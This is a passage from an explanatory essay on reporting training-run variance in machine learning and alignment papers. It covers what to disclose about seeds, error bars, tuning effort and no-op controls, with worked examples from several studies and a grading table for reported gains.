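| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Number of training runs in each arm | A gain that rests on one lucky run |
| What varied between runs | Runs that share the same luck, such as five fine-tunings of one midtrained model |
| Every run's score | An average that hides a failed run |
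| What the error bars measure | Evaluation noise presented as training noise |
| Tuning attempts in each arm | A well-tuned method compared with an untuned baseline |
| Failed and excluded runs, with reasons | A gain that appears only after bad runs are dropped |
| Number of ideas, settings and checkpoints tried | The winner's curse |
| How the winner was chosen, and on which data | A selection-set score presented as a held-out score |
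| Held-out results of new runs, with an interval | A gain that disappears on retraining |

Most of this fits in a few lines. For the ten invented runs analysed earlier, the team could write:

> We trained five models with each method, changing the adapter's starting weights and the data order. The baseline models carried out 22, 31, 18, 27 and 24% of 1,000 harmful requests, and the new models 15, 24, 12, 21 and 19%. The new method's average was 6.2 points lower (95% interval from a t-test on run averages: −0.9 to 13.3). We used default settings for both methods, tried no other ideas and excluded no runs.

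Error bars and significance tests are easy to misread. In the main results of *SHARD*, a method for making answers safe and helpful, asterisks mark significance in a t-test across three equal splits of the test data. An appendix reports prompt-by-prompt tests of the fine-tuned models, with nearly all p-values below 0.001. Both tests measure variation between prompts, so neither shows whether the gains would appear again if the models were retrained.

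Removing one source of noise can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned off random sampling of answers so that differences between methods would come only from fine-tuning. But those differences still include random variation between training runs. Many of the paper's gains are below one point, such as a rise from 84.65% to 85.26% on a knowledge test, so repeated training runs are needed to judge them.

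### What conferences require

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that reviewers can see. In recent years it has included a question on error bars and statistical significance, and under its guidelines authors should state which source of variation the error bars capture. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and one acceptable justification, according to a copy of the instructions in a *paper information checklist*, is that error bars "would be too computationally expensive". The paper on shortening models' reasoning, quoted in the opening section, gave essentially this answer.

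Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out individual scores. NeurIPS (2026) limits papers to nine pages but doesn't count the checklist or technical appendices. ICML (2026), another large machine learning conference, allows eight pages plus appendices of any length.

An older checklist, the *Reproducibility Checklist* used in 2021 by the language technology conference NAACL, was more specific about tuning. It asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter, and the criterion for choosing the final values. Dodge and others had argued for reporting this effort in *Show Your Work* (2019). They showed that which of two models performs better can depend on how many tuning attempts each receives, and recommended plotting the expected best score against the number of attempts so that readers can compare the methods at equal effort.

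Other rules address reproducibility, but a result from a single run can be exactly reproducible without showing that the gain exceeds the noise. For example, under the guidelines of IJCAI, a general AI conference, a paper without code can avoid the grade "irreproducible" if it describes the work well enough that an expert who was given the code could confidently repeat the main results.

Rules prompted by AI-generated research have a similar gap. ICML (2026) introduced a policy against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, because generative AI has made the problem worse. Reviewers must treat an author's other submissions to the conference as prior work. This discourages authors from using a pipeline to turn 150 ideas into 150 papers, but they can still try 150 ideas and publish only the best, so they also need to disclose how many they tried.

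NeurIPS (2026) lets authors submit a paper as a negative result, which gives teams somewhere to publish disappointing runs. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) is a guide for AI agents that try to reproduce the conference's papers, with a page for each major claim listing the setup, runs and results. If agents make replication easier, outsiders will be able to add their own runs, which will make complete reports more useful.

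### Measure what noise looks like

*Phantom Gains*, the study of models trained on their own answers, shows how reporting only the trained model's results can mislead. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds and counted the problems it newly solved and those it no longer solved. They also ran the same tests on an untrained copy. Any change in the untrained copy's results had to be noise, so those results gave a measured null, the apparent effect when nothing has changed.

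One of their measures was the expansion rate. Among problems the original model failed in all 128 attempts, it is the share that the trained model solves at least once in 128 attempts. Researchers use it as evidence that training has added a new ability. But the untrained copy had an expansion rate of 28%, because it solved 7 of 25 such problems in a second set of 128 attempts, each exactly once.

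Requiring two successes did not fix this, even though the untrained copy's rate fell to zero. Every training experiment had begun by testing the same untrained model, so Xu and colleagues already had 11 such evaluations and could compare each with every other. The rate averaged 5.8% over those 110 comparisons. One self-training method had scored 4.8%, which would have looked like a small real gain against a null of zero.

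Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the threshold. They pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model into 1,408 attempts per problem and tested whether each trained model's success rate was significantly higher, correcting for the number of problems. When they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model, they found no improvements.

The study describes seven such failures.

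| Failure | Conclusion without a control | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | An untrained model lost nine problems and gained six | It lost one and gained none with 128 answers per problem |
| One success counts as a new ability | Self-training expanded ability by 14% | The untrained copy's rate was 28% |
| Fixed limit on answer length | Training on a stronger model's answers did the most damage | Up to 65% of answers were cut off, and accuracy rose among those that finished |
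| Too few problems | Two self-training methods do not differ | The test had 24 gains and losses to analyse and needed about 249 per method |
| One training seed | Training on majority answers destroys less than training on correct ones | Two more seeds reversed the order |
| Too few safety prompts | Self-training cut refusals by 10 points | The drop disappeared with 50 prompts |
| Null measured once | The two-success rule gives no false gains | Its average false rate was 5.8% |

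They write that each failure reverses a finding, but this is too strong for the fourth. When they repeated the comparison on 1,163 problems with one seed, the result was more informative, but they still found no significant difference (p = 0.41).

The safety example also remains unresolved. Three repetitions of the 50-prompt test on the same trained model gave changes in refusals of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the second was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that any change is smaller than about 11 points, but that range could still include a loss that a developer would care about.

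From these failures they draw seven practices:

- Report a no-op control for every statistic, with an interval.
- Give the control the same design as the trained arm, including the number of checkpoints.
- Estimate each problem's success rate from many answers.
- Test each problem against a pooled baseline instead of using a threshold.
- Record answer length at every checkpoint.
- Calculate power before comparing gains and losses.
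- Train with at least three seeds and score them all on the same problems.

Five of the seven need no new experiments, but the controls also need enough repetitions. The estimate of the null took nine evaluations of the untrained model to settle within 2 points of its final value.

### What three seeds can show

With three seeds, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 88% if a method fails in half of its runs, but only 27% if it fails in a tenth of them.

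Xu and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer. They ran it with three seeds, using the same problems in the same order. In the first round, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.3% to 29.5% with one seed and from 17.6% to 20.8% with another, but fell from 17.6% to zero with the third. Later rounds showed that all three runs were heading for collapse, with the models repeating themselves until they reached the length limit. A team that tried only the first seed and stopped after one round could have reported an 11-point gain.

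Three collapses in three runs are strong evidence of a problem with that setup, but they don't establish how often runs collapse. At 95% confidence, the true collapse rate could be as low as 37%.

Three seeds are much less useful for establishing a gain. Training on correct answers changed accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, while training on majority answers changed it by 4.0, −2.8 and −1.0. The averages differ by 6 points, but Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09 and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 14 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the majority-answer method, whose results had a standard deviation almost five times as large.

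A three-seed minimum is therefore a reasonable check for instability. It can't replace the power calculation, since three runs per arm reliably detect only effects of about three standard deviations or more.

### How many studies repeat their runs

The best recent count comes from research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% tested the results of two or more complete reruns on data beyond the development tasks, and 73% either reported a single run or didn't state how many there were.

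Error bars appeared with the main result in 46 studies (51%), but only 23 studies reported more than one complete run. The error bars in at least 23 studies must therefore have measured something other than variation between complete runs. Only 19% of studies included a control with shuffled, random or missing feedback, which would show how much improvement selection alone produces.

The audit's measurements vary in reliability. An AI assistant coded the studies first, and a human who couldn't see its answers coded a random sample of 30. The table gives their agreement and Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

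| Question about the study | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Did it test two or more complete reruns? | 97% | 0.87 |
| Did it report uncertainty? | 93% | 0.86 |
| Did it use test tasks that played no part in selection? | 67% | 0.36 |
| Did it allow for noise when accepting changes? | 80% | 0.14 |

The last row shows why κ is useful. Few studies allowed for noise, so two coders who usually answered "no" would often agree even if they disagreed about which studies did.

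A third reader settled the disagreements and sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. The assistant's errors probably made the studies' evaluation look better than it was. Across all 90 studies, 60% appear to have used test tasks that played no part in selection, but among the 22 in the checked sample, the share was 45%. The checked sample also supports the finding that reruns are rare, with an even lower figure of 14%.

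These percentages aren't a direct estimate of how often alignment papers repeat their training, because the audit selected papers by the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and many of them improve prompts or software without retraining a model. The audit is most relevant to automated alignment pipelines, which use similar loops.

The audit also collected examples of repeated runs. In one system, researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later scores. In another, researchers compared an AI-discovered research agent with a human-designed one, using three seeds each. The AI-discovered agent scored 0.780 and the human-designed one 0.782, which the researchers reported as inconclusive.

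### The dispute over minimum seed counts

The main objection to a strict minimum is cost. Three runs take three times the compute, so a rule that a large company can easily afford could exclude a university group. A minimum could also keep out results from the largest models, which are often the ones people use. Some work is valuable before anyone can test it thoroughly, and NeurIPS has a contribution type for novel ideas "with scope beyond what can be validated in a single paper".

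A fixed minimum number of runs also doesn't account for the size of the effect. One run may be good evidence for a 30-point gain when σ is 3 points, but three runs are weak evidence for a 1-point gain. A team can easily meet the minimum dishonestly by running ten seeds and reporting the best three.

For small fine-tuning experiments, extra training runs often cost less than the objection implies. Xu and colleagues spent $282 of their $3,171 total on two extra seeds for each of two methods. Most of their budget went on sampling answers, and they saved money by testing the extra models on 175 problems instead of 1,163. A small group can also test on fewer problems to pay for more training runs.

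This reply doesn't help a team whose single run uses its whole budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend that such a team limit its claim to that run. The team can still publish what happened and release its code, but it shouldn't write that the method reliably works. A developer that wants to rely on the method can pay for the confirmation runs, since it has more to lose from a false safety claim and usually has more compute.

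Requiring disclosure is therefore better than setting a universal minimum number of runs. Any group can report how many runs it made, how many ideas it tried and what its error bars represent. Reviewers can then require more runs when the claim is broader than the evidence supports. Three seeds per arm is still a sensible default when a training run costs tens of dollars.

### Grade a reported gain

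The table applies these rules to reported gains of 6 and 3 points when σ is 3 points in both arms. The one-run row uses that σ from earlier experiments, while in the rows with several runs σ is estimated from those runs' scores, which is why three runs narrow the interval so little. In the fourth row, each of 150 ideas gets one run and the baseline average is known precisely. In the last row, the gain comes only from the new runs.

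Readers need to know how many ideas were tried before they can choose the right row. If an automated pipeline reports one run of its method and omits the number of ideas tried, readers should assume the fourth row applies.

| Evidence reported | 6-point gain, 95% interval | 3-point gain, 95% interval | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per arm | −2.3 to 14.3 | −5.3 to 11.3 | Weak: a reason to make more runs |
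| Three runs per arm | −0.8 to 12.8 | −3.8 to 9.8 | Suggestive for 6 points, weak for 3 |
| Ten runs per arm | 3.2 to 8.8 | 0.2 to 5.8 | Strong for 6 points, borderline for 3 |
| Best of 150, no confirmation | No valid interval: the best of 150 worthless ideas does this well 97% of the time | No valid interval: the best of 150 worthless ideas almost always does this well | No evidence of a real gain |
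| Best of 150, then ten new runs each of the winner and the baseline | 3.2 to 8.8 | 0.2 to 5.8 | Strong for 6 points, borderline for 3 |
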